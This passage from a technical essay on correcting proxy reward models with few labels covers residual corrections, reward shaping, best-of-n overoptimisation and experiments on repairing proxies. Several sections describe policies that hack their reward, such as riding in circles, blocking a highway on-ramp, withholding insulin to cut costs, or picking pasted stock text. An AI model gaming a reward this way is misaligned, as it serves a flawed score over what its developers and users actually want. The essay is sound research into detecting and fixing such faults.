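| 320 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.055 |

With kernel smoothing, either correction was more accurate with 40 labels than learning from scratch was with 320. However, kernel smoothing was a poor learner for this task. Kernel ridge regression matched the best error in this table with 80 labels and no proxy, so changing the learner could help as much as using the proxy. The choice between the two corrections mattered least, since their errors under kernel smoothing differed by at most 0.004, about the size of the reported standard deviations. With kernel ridge regression, the multiplicative correction did worse than the additive one at 20 labels (0.095 against 0.066), but they were almost equal at 320 (0.042 against 0.041).

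The second experiment tried to predict people's response times from brain scans. The 28 subjects performed a Stroop task, which typically involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. For each subject, the proxy came from 300 observations of the other subjects, and the labels were 80 of the subject's own trials. Du and colleagues report R², the share of the variation a model explains, which is zero for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

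With kernel ridge regression, the average R² was −0.88 for the proxy alone, 0.10 for learning from scratch, 0.11 for the additive correction (the scaled proxy plus g) and 0.09 for the multiplicative form. The last three averages are practically the same, but the additive results were much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.24 from scratch. The form mattered more with kernel smoothing, where the additive correction averaged 0.12 while the multiplicative form and learning from scratch both stayed near zero. The experiment used only one number of labels, so it doesn't show how many labels either correction would save.

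Minami and colleagues used another robot arm, with seven joints, to see what happens when the proxy has little to do with the target. The task was to predict the torque at one joint, using the internal features of a network trained on the other six. Joint 1 is at the base of the arm and its torque has little connection to the others, whereas the torque at joint 7, at the far end, depends strongly on them. The typical (root mean square) errors were:

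| Method | Joint 1, 10 labels | Joint 1, 50 labels | Joint 7, 10 labels | Joint 7, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 18.9 | 10.8 | 2.13 | 1.05 |
| Additive | 21.2 | 15.1 | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Multiplicative | 22.1 | 16.7 | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| g₁ + g₂g₃, fitted together | 18.8 | 11.1 | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning the network | 20.5 | 11.1 | 1.62 | 0.79 |

On joint 7, all four ways of using the network beat learning from scratch, and fine-tuning did best. The additive correction needed between 30 and 40 labels to match what learning from scratch achieved with 50. On joint 1, the additive and multiplicative corrections did much worse than learning from scratch. Both methods first fit a model to the network's features, then held that model fixed while learning the correction. When the first model was poor, the correction had to undo its mistakes using the same few labels. Fitting all three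 functions together avoided most of the harm, because the learner could shrink the part that depended on the network.

The extra flexibility did little harm here, since a version without the product, g₁ + g₃, had almost the same errors as the full form (10.9 on joint 1 and 0.88 on joint 7, with 50 labels). The gain can also be small. In a test closer to judging text, Minami and colleagues predicted the review scores of scientific papers from their abstracts, using 8,166 training examples and features from four language models. Adding the term g₂g₃, which uses the words of the abstract directly, reduced the error by less than 0.5% in every case.

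When it isn't clear which form to use, the developer can try several and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out labels. Du and colleagues prove that, with enough held-out labels, the chosen form's error beyond the noise is on average of the same order as the best candidate's, and that the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A form with a continuous setting, such as α, can be treated as a finite list of closely spaced values. Including G(a, b) = b, which ignores the proxy, gives the protection against a useless proxy mentioned earlier.

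By Hoeffding's inequality, for errors between 0 and 1, measuring every candidate's error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 254 held-out labels for 4 candidates, 530 for a thousand and 875 for a million. Trying one more form therefore requires very few extra labels. A margin of 0.1 is far too coarse to separate the forms in the robot-arm experiment, where they differed by a few thousandths, but failing to separate forms that are nearly equal does little harm.

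Selection is least reliable when labels are scarcest, which is also when the proxy could help most. In the earlier kernel ridge regression table, the additive correction did much worse with 10 labels than learning from scratch. Setting α to zero would have made the two methods identical, so if Du and colleagues tried zero, 10 labels were too few for cross-validation to choose it reliably.

### A pilot test

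A developer can get some idea of the right form from a small pilot. For example, the help desk could ask the expert to score 400 randomly chosen answers, and to score 50 of them a second time to measure the noise. It would use 300 for fitting and 100 for testing.

The first step is to plot the residual y − p against the proxy's score p. If the plain additive form is right and the error is unrelated to the proxy's score, the residuals will show no trend. If the proxy is on the wrong scale, they will rise or fall steadily, with a slope of α − 1. If a multiplicative correction is right, their spread will usually grow with the size of the proxy's score. A gated error leaves most residuals near zero and the rest in a separate group. Within that group, the residual falls by about one point for each point the proxy's score rises, because the expert's score there is unrelated to the proxy's.

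The developer then fits each form, and a model that ignores the proxy, to 75, 150 and 300 of the labels and tests them all on the same 100 answers. This gives a short learning curve for each form. If the company plans to buy 5,000 labels, it should compare how the curves are trending, because the form with the lowest error at 300 labels may not be the best at 5,000.

A pilot of this size can't detect small differences between forms. If the noise has variance 1 and two forms typically differ by 0.2 in their predictions, the difference between their measured squared errors has a standard error of about 0.04. If one form were exactly right, we would expect the true difference to be no larger than that, so the pilot could easily rank the two forms in the wrong order.

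It will also miss rare failures. If a region covers 0.1% of all answers, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none from it. Even a region that covers 1% would contribute only about four answers, and identifying such a region among a thousand candidates took about eight in the example above.

The pilot also cannot show when a correction will stop helping. In the earlier example based on Cai and Pu's theory, the correction stopped saving labels only after about 15,600 labels, so with 400 it would look like a clear success.

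## Which errors need correcting once a policy is trained on the reward

The pilot test above evaluates a correction by its average error on randomly chosen answers. That is the right measure if the company only wants to score answers. But if it trains a policy on the reward, an error matters only if it changes what the policy does. Some large errors don't, so the correction doesn't need to fix them. Others occur on answers so rare that a random sample would miss them, but a trained policy may produce mostly those answers.

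### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

In a task with several steps, the reward depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can add

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

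to the reward without changing which policies are best. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. This is potential-based shaping, and developers use it to guide a learner towards its goal.

To see why it is harmless, add up the extra reward along a path from s₀ to s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials in between cancel. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as the path gets longer, so every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount. Individual steps in a loop can still earn extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

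Bonuses that aren't based on a potential can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, it would have lost exactly as much reward by riding away as it gained by riding back.

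Suppose a delivery robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid of cells from the bottom left corner to the top right, moving only right or up. There are 24 possible moves between neighbouring cells and 20 routes, each six moves long. One cell is a school playground. The expert takes off 5 points for entering it and gives 0 for every other move. The proxy gives 2 points for entering the playground, because it is quiet, and also adds Φ(new cell) − Φ(old cell) to every move, where Φ is an arbitrary function. Without discounting, the Φ terms add up to the same constant on every route, so the proxy's total for a route is that constant, plus 2 if the route crosses the playground.

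If neighbouring cells have different potentials, the proxy gives the wrong reward for almost every move. But the robot's only mistake is to cross the playground, and deducting more than 2 points for that cell fixes it. By the simplified count used earlier, learning a separate correction for each of the 24 moves takes about 2,100 labels, while learning the size of one deduction and which of the 14 cells between start and finish it applies to takes about 400.

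The developer gets this saving only if the expert compares whole routes, because the harmless differences then cancel. If the expert scores single moves instead, the labels contain all those differences, and a learner will fit them too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for unlimited data. Noisy comparisons of complete paths leave the shaping term undetermined (provided Φ is equal at all starting states), while comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible move.

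In a fixed environment, a developer can ignore more than shaping. Skalse and colleagues also describe every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. For single answers, these are the changes that keep the best answer scoring highest. Suppose the four answers from the first example all respond to the same question. The proxy gives A and B 5 points each, and B is wrong. Taking even 0.1 points off wrong answers makes A the unique best. The full residual is 2 × (blunt) − 3 × (wrong), but here the correction needs only the term for wrong answers, and only the sign of that term matters.

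Such a minimal correction is fragile. If the company's model can't produce A, the corrected proxy picks B, which it scores at 4.9 points, although the expert prefers C. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that a reward good enough for one environment can be essentially arbitrary in another where actions have different consequences.

A correction also saves fewer labels when the policy has to stay close to a starting model. Under the formula given earlier for such policies, the probability of each answer depends on the size of its reward, so the only errors that have no effect are those that shift the reward of every answer to a question by the same amount. Errors among bad answers still matter little. With β = 0.5, scoring 4 points below the best answer reduces an answer's odds relative to the best by a factor of about 3,000, so getting its score wrong by a point hardly affects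 the policy.

### Errors that a policy makes common

Suppose the help desk's proxy is exactly right on 99% of answers, whose true rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on an open-ended scale. The other 1% are pasted stock text, with a true reward of 1 but a proxy score of 10. The company generates n answers to each question and sends the one with the highest proxy score, a simple form of optimisation called best-of-n sampling. If n is 100, the chance that at least one answer is pasted text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the company sends a pasted answer whenever there is one.

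| Answers to choose from | Chance of sending pasted text | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.20 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

Using the proxy to choose from 10 answers works well, but using it to choose from 100 gives worse results than sending the first answer. Without the fault, the best of 100 would have a true reward of about 5.5. The proxy's average absolute error is only 0.09 points on random answers, which looks excellent in a pilot test, but 5.7 points on the answers the company sends.

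Scoring answers too low does much less harm. If the proxy gave 9 points too few to a random 1% of ordinary answers, its average error would be the same, but the best of 100 would lose less than 0.01 points, because there are nearly always other good answers to choose from. The loss would be larger if the proxy underrated exactly the best answers. So a developer who plans to optimise the reward needs a correction mainly where the proxy scores answers too high. That correction can be rough. Taking 7 points off pasted text, when 9 would be right, leaves it with 3, well below the best ordinary answers.

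### Labelling what the policy produces

The fault is also easy to find for the same reason. Labeling a random answer reveals it 1% of the time, while labeling the best of 100 reveals it 63% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the company needs to label only 3 of the answers it would send, instead of about 300 random ones.

This saving is separate from the saving due to a simple correction. The gated correction described earlier needed 100 labels inside its region to learn a single number, or 1,000 to learn ten weights. The total number of labels depends on where they fall:

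| What the developer learns inside the region | Random answers | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 10,000 | about 160 |
| Ten weights | 100,000 | about 1,600 |

The simpler correction divides the number of labels needed by 10, and labelling the optimised output divides it by 63. Comparing the top right cell with the bottom left would show a factor of more than 600, most of it unrelated to the form of the correction. A developer who learns the full reward can also label optimised output, so a fair test of a correction has to give both learners labels from the same kind of source.

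In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) show how much placement can reduce the number of labels needed, even without a learned correction. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and a reward model that had no earlier proxy to build on, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the offline version, all the labelled answers came from the starting model. In the best version, they came from the current policy, and a measure of the reward model's uncertainty guided which pairs to label. The best version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline version's performance with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they project that this factor of ten would grow to a thousand at a million comparisons. Part of the gain comes from a change to the training rule that stops performance from collapsing, rather than from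 placement.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing labels that distinguish between the policies that might still be best. In the paper's opening example, a robot has four steps to collect food and doesn't know how much a person likes each of four items. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn.

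Lindner and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 labels, the policy fell short of the best possible return by 2.4 for one robot and 2.2 for the other, compared with 11.8 and 15 when the labels were chosen at random. The learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. Choosing labels this way took up to 40 hours of computing per run, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. On a few standard tasks, a version built on neural networks did worse than random labelling. They started without a proxy, but their method works with any reward model that includes uncertainty estimates, so a developer could start from a proxy instead.

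Labels on optimised output miss most of the answers that the proxy underrates, because a policy rarely produces them. If the proxy gives low scores to short, correct answers, the company could label its chosen answers for years without learning that customers would be happier with short ones. Some labels on randomly sampled answers are therefore still necessary, and a pilot test needs them anyway to estimate the average error.

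With comparisons, the developer also has to choose the second answer in each pair. If the developer compares the two highest-scoring answers out of 100, only 37% of pairs contain one answer with pasted text and one ordinary answer, because in 26% both have pasted text. If the developer compares the top answer with a random one, about 63% of pairs contain one of each.

### Repairs that expose the next fault

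Suppose the proxy has ten separate faults like this one. Each affects a different 1% of answers. The proxy scores each of these groups slightly differently, but it scores all ten above every ordinary answer. The company labels its best-of-100 output, finds the fault with the highest score and repairs it. The fault with the next-highest score then ranks first.

| Faults repaired | Average error on random answers | Chance of sending a faulty answer |
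|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 99.4% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Each repair lowers the average error by the same amount, but the company sees almost no benefit until the last few repairs. After five, it might reasonably but wrongly conclude that corrections don't work.

Labelling optimised output also saves less as the number of faults grows. If each repair takes 8 labels inside the faulty region, one repair takes about 13 labels on best-of-100 output, and ten take at most about 130. A random sample of 800 answers contains on average 8 from each region, so the same sample can be used for all ten repairs. The saving therefore falls from a factor of 63 for one fault to about 6 for ten.

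Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with small language models, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences. In each round they collected preferences over the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the learned reward model and trained a policy on it. The gap between the learned and the true reward narrowed from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

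Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, partly because it had four times as many labels as a single round and partly because old labels stop a retrained model from repeating old mistakes. But a reward model trained only on the newest round's labels also produced a much better policy than the first round's reward model, which had the same number of labels. The first policy's true reward collapsed when training took it far from the starting model, while the later policy's stayed positive. This improvement must come from which answers the labels covered, although producing those answers required the earlier rounds' labels.

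How many rounds a developer needs depends on how many faults there are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that designers can usually patch any one fault after finding it, but that there are too many to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on the bits of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimise it safely:

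$$\text{bits}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\,D(v\,\|\,u)$$

Here v is the lowest true reward that counts as safe, and u is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. D is the relative entropy between coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The attainability p_att is the agent's best chance, averaged over environments, of bringing about any single outcome. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so a developer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them.

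The main theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. A correction that takes points off all pasted text works because that assumption is false, so one weight can repair every fault of that kind. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to outcomes that fall into groups with equal rewards, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous because each group may be as hard to bring about as a single outcome. The case for simple corrections therefore depends on how many kinds of fault there are, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. The theorem also covers only rewards that the developer fixes before training, so the bound does not apply to repairing a proxy round by round. Marklund and colleagues suggest that feedback during training would ease the burden.

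### How much true reward a number of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy's true reward can rise above the starting model's when the developer has only M comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given question with probability p. The starting model knows nothing about the rewards, and the trained policy may differ from it by a relative entropy of at most K. They prove that the average gain is at most

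$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K in this formula limits the gain from optimisation, and the logarithm limits the gain from labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question at hand. The developer knows nothing about any other answers, so the policy can't do better on average than the best of those 2pM. The average maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

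For best-of-N sampling, the usual value of K is log N − (N − 1)/N. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, this gives:

| Answers to choose from | K | Largest possible gain | Comparisons at which both limits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.7 | about 150 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.7 | about 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.4 | about 18,000 |

With fewer comparisons than the last column shows, the limit from labels is the lower one. A developer who optimises lightly therefore needs far fewer labels than one who optimises hard. Each extra label also raises the limit by much less as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 comparisons the limit from labels is 2.5, and doubling that limit takes about 9.7 million comparisons.

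Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this bound. Their method picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair. The gain it achieves has the same form as the bound, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large M and K, the bound and the achieved gain differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noise in the comparisons changes the constants but not the form.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the expert, and much smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each learned reward, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in log M explained almost as much (99.0%), so that test doesn't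 distinguish between the two, though tests with larger models favoured √(log M). They used the true reward to find the best N, and a developer would need further labels to do the same.

The theorem assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, which rules out labelling optimised output. The limit from labels probably still holds without this assumption, because M comparisons still involve at most 2M answers and each new answer is a fresh draw. But a developer can get closer to the limit by choosing each pair based on earlier results. Comparing every pair among 1,000 answers takes 499,500 comparisons, whereas a standard sorting method that chooses pairs this way takes about 9,000 if the labels have no noise.

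The theorem also doesn't limit what a developer can achieve with both a proxy and labels, because it assumes that all information about rewards comes from the M comparisons. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and the two are jointly normal. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers by the proxy alone then gains about 2.9 standard deviations. By the bound, with p = 0.01 again, a developer without the proxy would need at least about 3,500 comparisons to match this. But joint normality excludes faults like the pasted text. If the proxy also greatly overrated 1% of answers, the answer it ranks highest out of 1,000 would almost always be one of them, and the developer would have to repair that fault before the proxy could save any comparisons at this level of optimisation.

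## Experiments that learn a correction from preferences

Cao and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both trained policies on a proxy reward plus a correction learned from comparisons, and their results seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues found that their method needed fewer comparisons than learning the full reward, but it did poorly when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran it as a baseline. The main difference is that a policy trained on the uncorrected proxy makes progress towards the goal in Cao and colleagues' tasks but exploits a fault in the proxy in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tasks.

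### A bounded correction for robot arms

In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the state s describes a robot arm and the objects around it, and a is the arm's next movement. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=p(s,a)+g\big(s,a,p(s,a)\big)$$

The correction g comes from three small neural networks, each ending in a tanh function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. This bound replaces the squared penalty in the paper's derivation. It limits the size of the correction but not its complexity, so the method doesn't assume that the error is sparse or smooth.

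The experiments used five tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks: pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a door, opening a window and unlocking a door. A program with access to the true reward replaced the expert. It compared pairs of 50-step segments, 50 pairs at a time, making 10,000 comparisons in total over a million training steps. The baseline was PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the full reward from the same kind of comparisons. Each method was run with five random seeds.

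There were four proxies. The "reach" proxy is minus the distance from the gripper to the object, the "move" proxy is minus the distance from the object to its target, and the "full" proxy is their sum. The "imitation" proxy is a reward that a network inferred from 50 demonstrations. These are the success rates, averaged over the whole of training:

| Method | All five tasks | Sweeping the puck |
|---|---|---|
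| PEBBLE, no proxy | 64.4% | 28.2% |
| Move proxy plus correction | 69.9% | 32.3% |
| Imitation proxy plus correction | 71.2% | 40.8% |
| Reach proxy plus correction | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| Full proxy plus correction | 77.8% | 48.8% |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 89.0% | 79.8% |

Because of the averaging, a method that learns faster scores higher even if every method ends at the same level. A second experiment is closer to a count of labels. It gives the final success rate on the button task with fewer comparisons:

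| Comparisons | PEBBLE | Move | Reach | Full | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 71.3% |
| 2,000 | 85.3% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 59.0% | 83.5% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 45.6% |

With the reach or full proxy, the corrected reward gave a higher success rate with 1,000 comparisons than PEBBLE achieved with 5,000, so it needed at most a fifth as many to match PEBBLE. With the imitation proxy, the corrected reward did worse than PEBBLE in every row.

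Cao and colleagues say that in most of their tasks, a policy can reach a high true reward by training on the full proxy alone. This makes the saving with the full proxy less impressive, since success with 1,000 comparisons doesn't show that the error was easy to learn if the task needs none. Unlocking the door is a better test because policies trained only on the proxies never exceeded 60% success, and the correction raised this to 100%.

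### Wrong labels, human labels and fine-tuning

The correction also depended heavily on accurate labels. On the button task, reversing a random 10% of the comparisons reduced average success from 71% to 18% for PEBBLE and from 88% to 33% for the corrected full proxy. The move proxy fell to 17% and lost its advantage.

When the program instead made mistakes with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, the averages hardly changed (75% for PEBBLE and 86% with the full proxy). The likely reason is that the true reward in these tasks can reach 10 points per step, so two 50-step segments often differ by far more than a few points. The Bradley-Terry model almost never reverses the label on such a pair, but random reversal does so 10% of the time. If a learned reward correctly scores one segment 20 points higher and the label is reversed, that label lowers the log-likelihood as much as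 29 comparisons in which the model gives both segments equal probability, so a few such labels can distort the whole fit.

Cao and colleagues also collected 400 comparisons from people on the window task, using the move proxy. The corrected proxy learned faster than PEBBLE, but they report only learning curves, not the number of labels saved. The interface showed a total reward for each segment to help undecided people, so the labels may not be fully independent human judgements. In some comparisons, though, most people preferred the segment with the lower total.

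Cao and colleagues tested fine-tuning on the button task with the imitation proxy. Continuing to train the proxy's own network on comparisons led to only 20% success, while adding a correction to the proxy led to 100%. They attribute the difference to the change of loss function between the two stages, which can abruptly change the gradients. In the robot-arm experiment by Minami and colleagues, both stages predicted torques, and fine-tuning did best on the joint most related to the others. The 20% result therefore suggests that switching from demonstrations to comparisons can cause problems, but it is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

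A version that learned from camera images offers some evidence that, in the two tasks tested, good features were not enough to replace a useful proxy score. At first, only the method using the imitation proxy had access to that proxy's image encoder. Cao and colleagues then gave the encoder to every method. PEBBLE still did poorly, especially at sweeping, but the hand-written proxies with a correction improved and overtook the imitation proxy.

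### A simpler target or better exploration

A proxy can reduce the number of comparisons needed by leaving a simpler function to learn. It can also do so by steering the policy towards useful behaviour from the first step, so that even the earliest comparisons are informative. Several of the results suggest the second explanation.

The reach proxy did better than the move proxy in the button task and both door tasks, even though the move proxy resembles the larger part of the true reward. In these tasks, the true reward gives up to 2 points for getting the gripper into position and up to 8 for moving the object, so we would expect the move proxy to leave less to learn. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good proxy rewards whatever the robot has to do first.

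The timing of the comparisons also mattered. PEBBLE reached 85% success on the button task with 2,000 comparisons, collected 10 at a time every 5,000 steps. With 2,500 comparisons, collected 50 at a time every 20,000 steps, it reached only 55%. The second schedule provided more labels but fewer chances to label PEBBLE's latest behaviour. With the full proxy, success was at least 98% on both schedules.

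The clearest case is a task in which a robot has to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. Cao and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm. After 800,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate was 0% and the corrected reach proxy's was 95%. A policy that never picks up the cube produces no segments in which the cube is picked up, so comparisons between its segments can't teach the reward, however simple that reward is.

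Cao and colleagues also set the proxy to zero, so the correction had to learn the full reward. With this change, their method did slightly worse than PEBBLE. They attribute the gap to having left out PEBBLE's warm-up phase, in which the arm practises varied movements before any comparisons arrive. This again suggests that early exploration matters, though its effect here was small.

### Can a bounded correction reverse a proxy?

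Cao and colleagues also tested a full proxy with its sign reversed, which rewards the arm for staying away from the object and keeping the object away from its target. A policy trained on this proxy alone failed, but one trained on the corrected version reached 100% success. They attribute this to the learner adjusting the correction to match the expert's preference for segments with lower proxy scores. A learner that receives p as an input should need few labels to do this, as in the earlier example of a proxy with every score reversed.

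The bound on the correction makes it possible to check this explanation. Suppose the proxy's scores for two states differ by Δ. Since g lies between −1 and 1, it always changes this difference by less than 2, so it can reverse the order of the two states only if Δ is below 2. Restoring a true gap of −Δ requires a change of 2Δ, which is possible only if Δ is below 1.

Whether the proxy's scores are this close together depends on their scale, which Cao and colleagues describe in two ways. If the scores are plain distances in metres, they will rarely differ by 2 for an arm that works within about a metre, so the correction can reverse nearly every pair. If they are standardised and roughly normal, about 16% of random pairs differ by more than 2. No correction within the bound could reverse those pairs, which would include many comparisons between finishing the task and being far from it.

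Cao and colleagues report that the correction soon outweighed the proxy. A correction smaller than 1 can do this only if the proxy's scores are also mostly smaller than 1, so plain distances seem more likely. Because a proxy this small is easy to outweigh, the correction may simply have learned the reward from the comparisons, as PEBBLE does, without using the reversed proxy.

The follow-up on the door-unlocking task fits this second explanation better, because the method learned more slowly with a reversed proxy than PEBBLE did. A learner that had detected the reversal early should have been faster, although the missing warm-up phase may account for some of the delay. Hiding p from the correction would test this directly. If the method reached 100% success just as quickly, it did not need to detect the reversal. Either way, the experiment shows that the method can succeed despite a bad proxy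 of this size, but it does not show that a reversed proxy saves labels.

### Repairing proxies that lead a policy astray

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose tasks known for reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high proxy reward by doing something the designer didn't want:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the policy learns | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gives extra reward at a sprinkler | To stay at the sprinkler | 361 |
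| Merging onto a highway | Measures average speed, not commute time | To block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Measures the cost of treatment, not health risk | To save money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | To keep restrictions high | 6,241 |

The method works in rounds and uses a reference policy, which can be trained to imitate a few human demonstrations. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected proxy, records k runs from each policy, and compares every run from one with every run from the other. This gives k² comparisons, with k equal to 19 in the first two tasks, 39 for insulin and 79 for the pandemic. The 361 comparisons in the tomato task therefore cover only 38 runs, and an expert who scored each run once would give 38 labels. The experiments simulated all the comparisons with the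 Bradley-Terry model.

The loss has three terms. Write τ for a run, g(τ) for the total correction over that run, and τ⁺ for the preferred run in a pair. D₁ contains the comparisons that the original proxy ranks correctly and D₂ those it gets wrong. The method chooses g to minimise

$$L_{\text{pref}}(p+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D_1|}\sum_{D_1}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D_2|}\sum_{D_2}g(\tau^{+})^2$$

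The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second discourages any correction to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The third discourages raising the score of a preferred run, so that the learner lowers the score of the rejected run instead. Both λ₁ and λ₂ start at 10 and are divided by the number of comparisons in D₁, so they shrink as correct comparisons accumulate.

In the earlier comparison between C (the blunt correct line) and B (the polite false promise), the third term makes the learner lower B's score instead of raising C's. C's score stays too low, but lowering B's score is reasonable when a policy will train on the reward, for the reasons given in the best-of-n example.

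After two rounds, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did substantially better than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched learning from scratch in the highway task. Two rounds used 722 comparisons in the tomato and highway tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic, which is more than most developers could collect from experts. Over nine random seeds, the method significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round of every task except the highway. No alternative significantly outperformed it once the comparisons had begun.

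In the tomato task, the proxy's error is simpler than the true reward. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, so a learner starting from scratch has to discover that a second visit earns nothing. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward every visit, and its policy stayed at one tomato. The proxy already has the right rule for tomatoes and is wrong only about the sprinkler, so correcting one cell is enough.

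In the insulin task, the true reward measures health risk and the proxy mainly measures cost, so the residual has to add the first and cancel the second. The residual is therefore at least as complicated as the true reward, except to the extent that hospital costs reflect poor health. The method still outperformed learning from scratch, so a simpler target can't explain all of its success.

The proxy has to contain some information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, their method failed to reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases. They could still repair a proxy that wrongly penalised some of the tomatoes, but doing so took more comparisons.

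### Why the same correction failed

The baseline modeled on Cao and colleagues' method compares runs of the current policy with one another. In the tomato task, that policy heads for the sprinkler and passes three tomatoes on the way. The expert prefers runs that water more of these three, so the correction raises their value. The next policy visits the same area and never finds the other tomatoes. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they all concern the same part of the grid.

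Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the method worked on robot arms because the proxies there led the policy towards the goal, which fits the evidence on the reach proxy. A proxy that steers the policy well also produces useful comparisons. When the proxy steers it badly, the reference policy provides the contrast needed for those comparisons.

Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy matters because of the states and actions it covers, not because of how well it performs.

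The method needs the extra loss terms as well as the comparison with a reference policy. With only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, it became less stable and reached lower returns in all four tasks. In the tomato task, the expert usually preferred the reference runs at first, so the learner assigned high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. The new policy then copied the reference and ignored the remaining tomatoes. The extra terms prevent this by lowering the sprinkler's score instead, so the original proxy can direct the policy to the other tomatoes.

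The loss wasn't enough on its own either, since adding it to the baselines that correct a proxy made them as data-efficient as the full method only in the highway task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried using half of each batch to compare runs of the current policy with each other. This slowed early progress in the tomato and pandemic tasks and reduced later performance in the insulin task, though it eventually improved the pandemic results.

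Repaired rewards don't always keep working under longer training. New policies trained on the repaired rewards improved with extra training on the pandemic task, but eventually got worse on the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward probably still contained faults that only longer training would expose.

### What the theory says about label savings

The theory gives little reason to expect a saving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write only that data efficiency "may increase" with a lower-dimensional correction, and their regret bound, mentioned earlier, ignores the quality of the proxy. For rewards that are linear in d features, and with the sizes of the features and weights fixed, the bound after T rounds is of order

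$$C_1\,\kappa\,d\sqrt{T}$$

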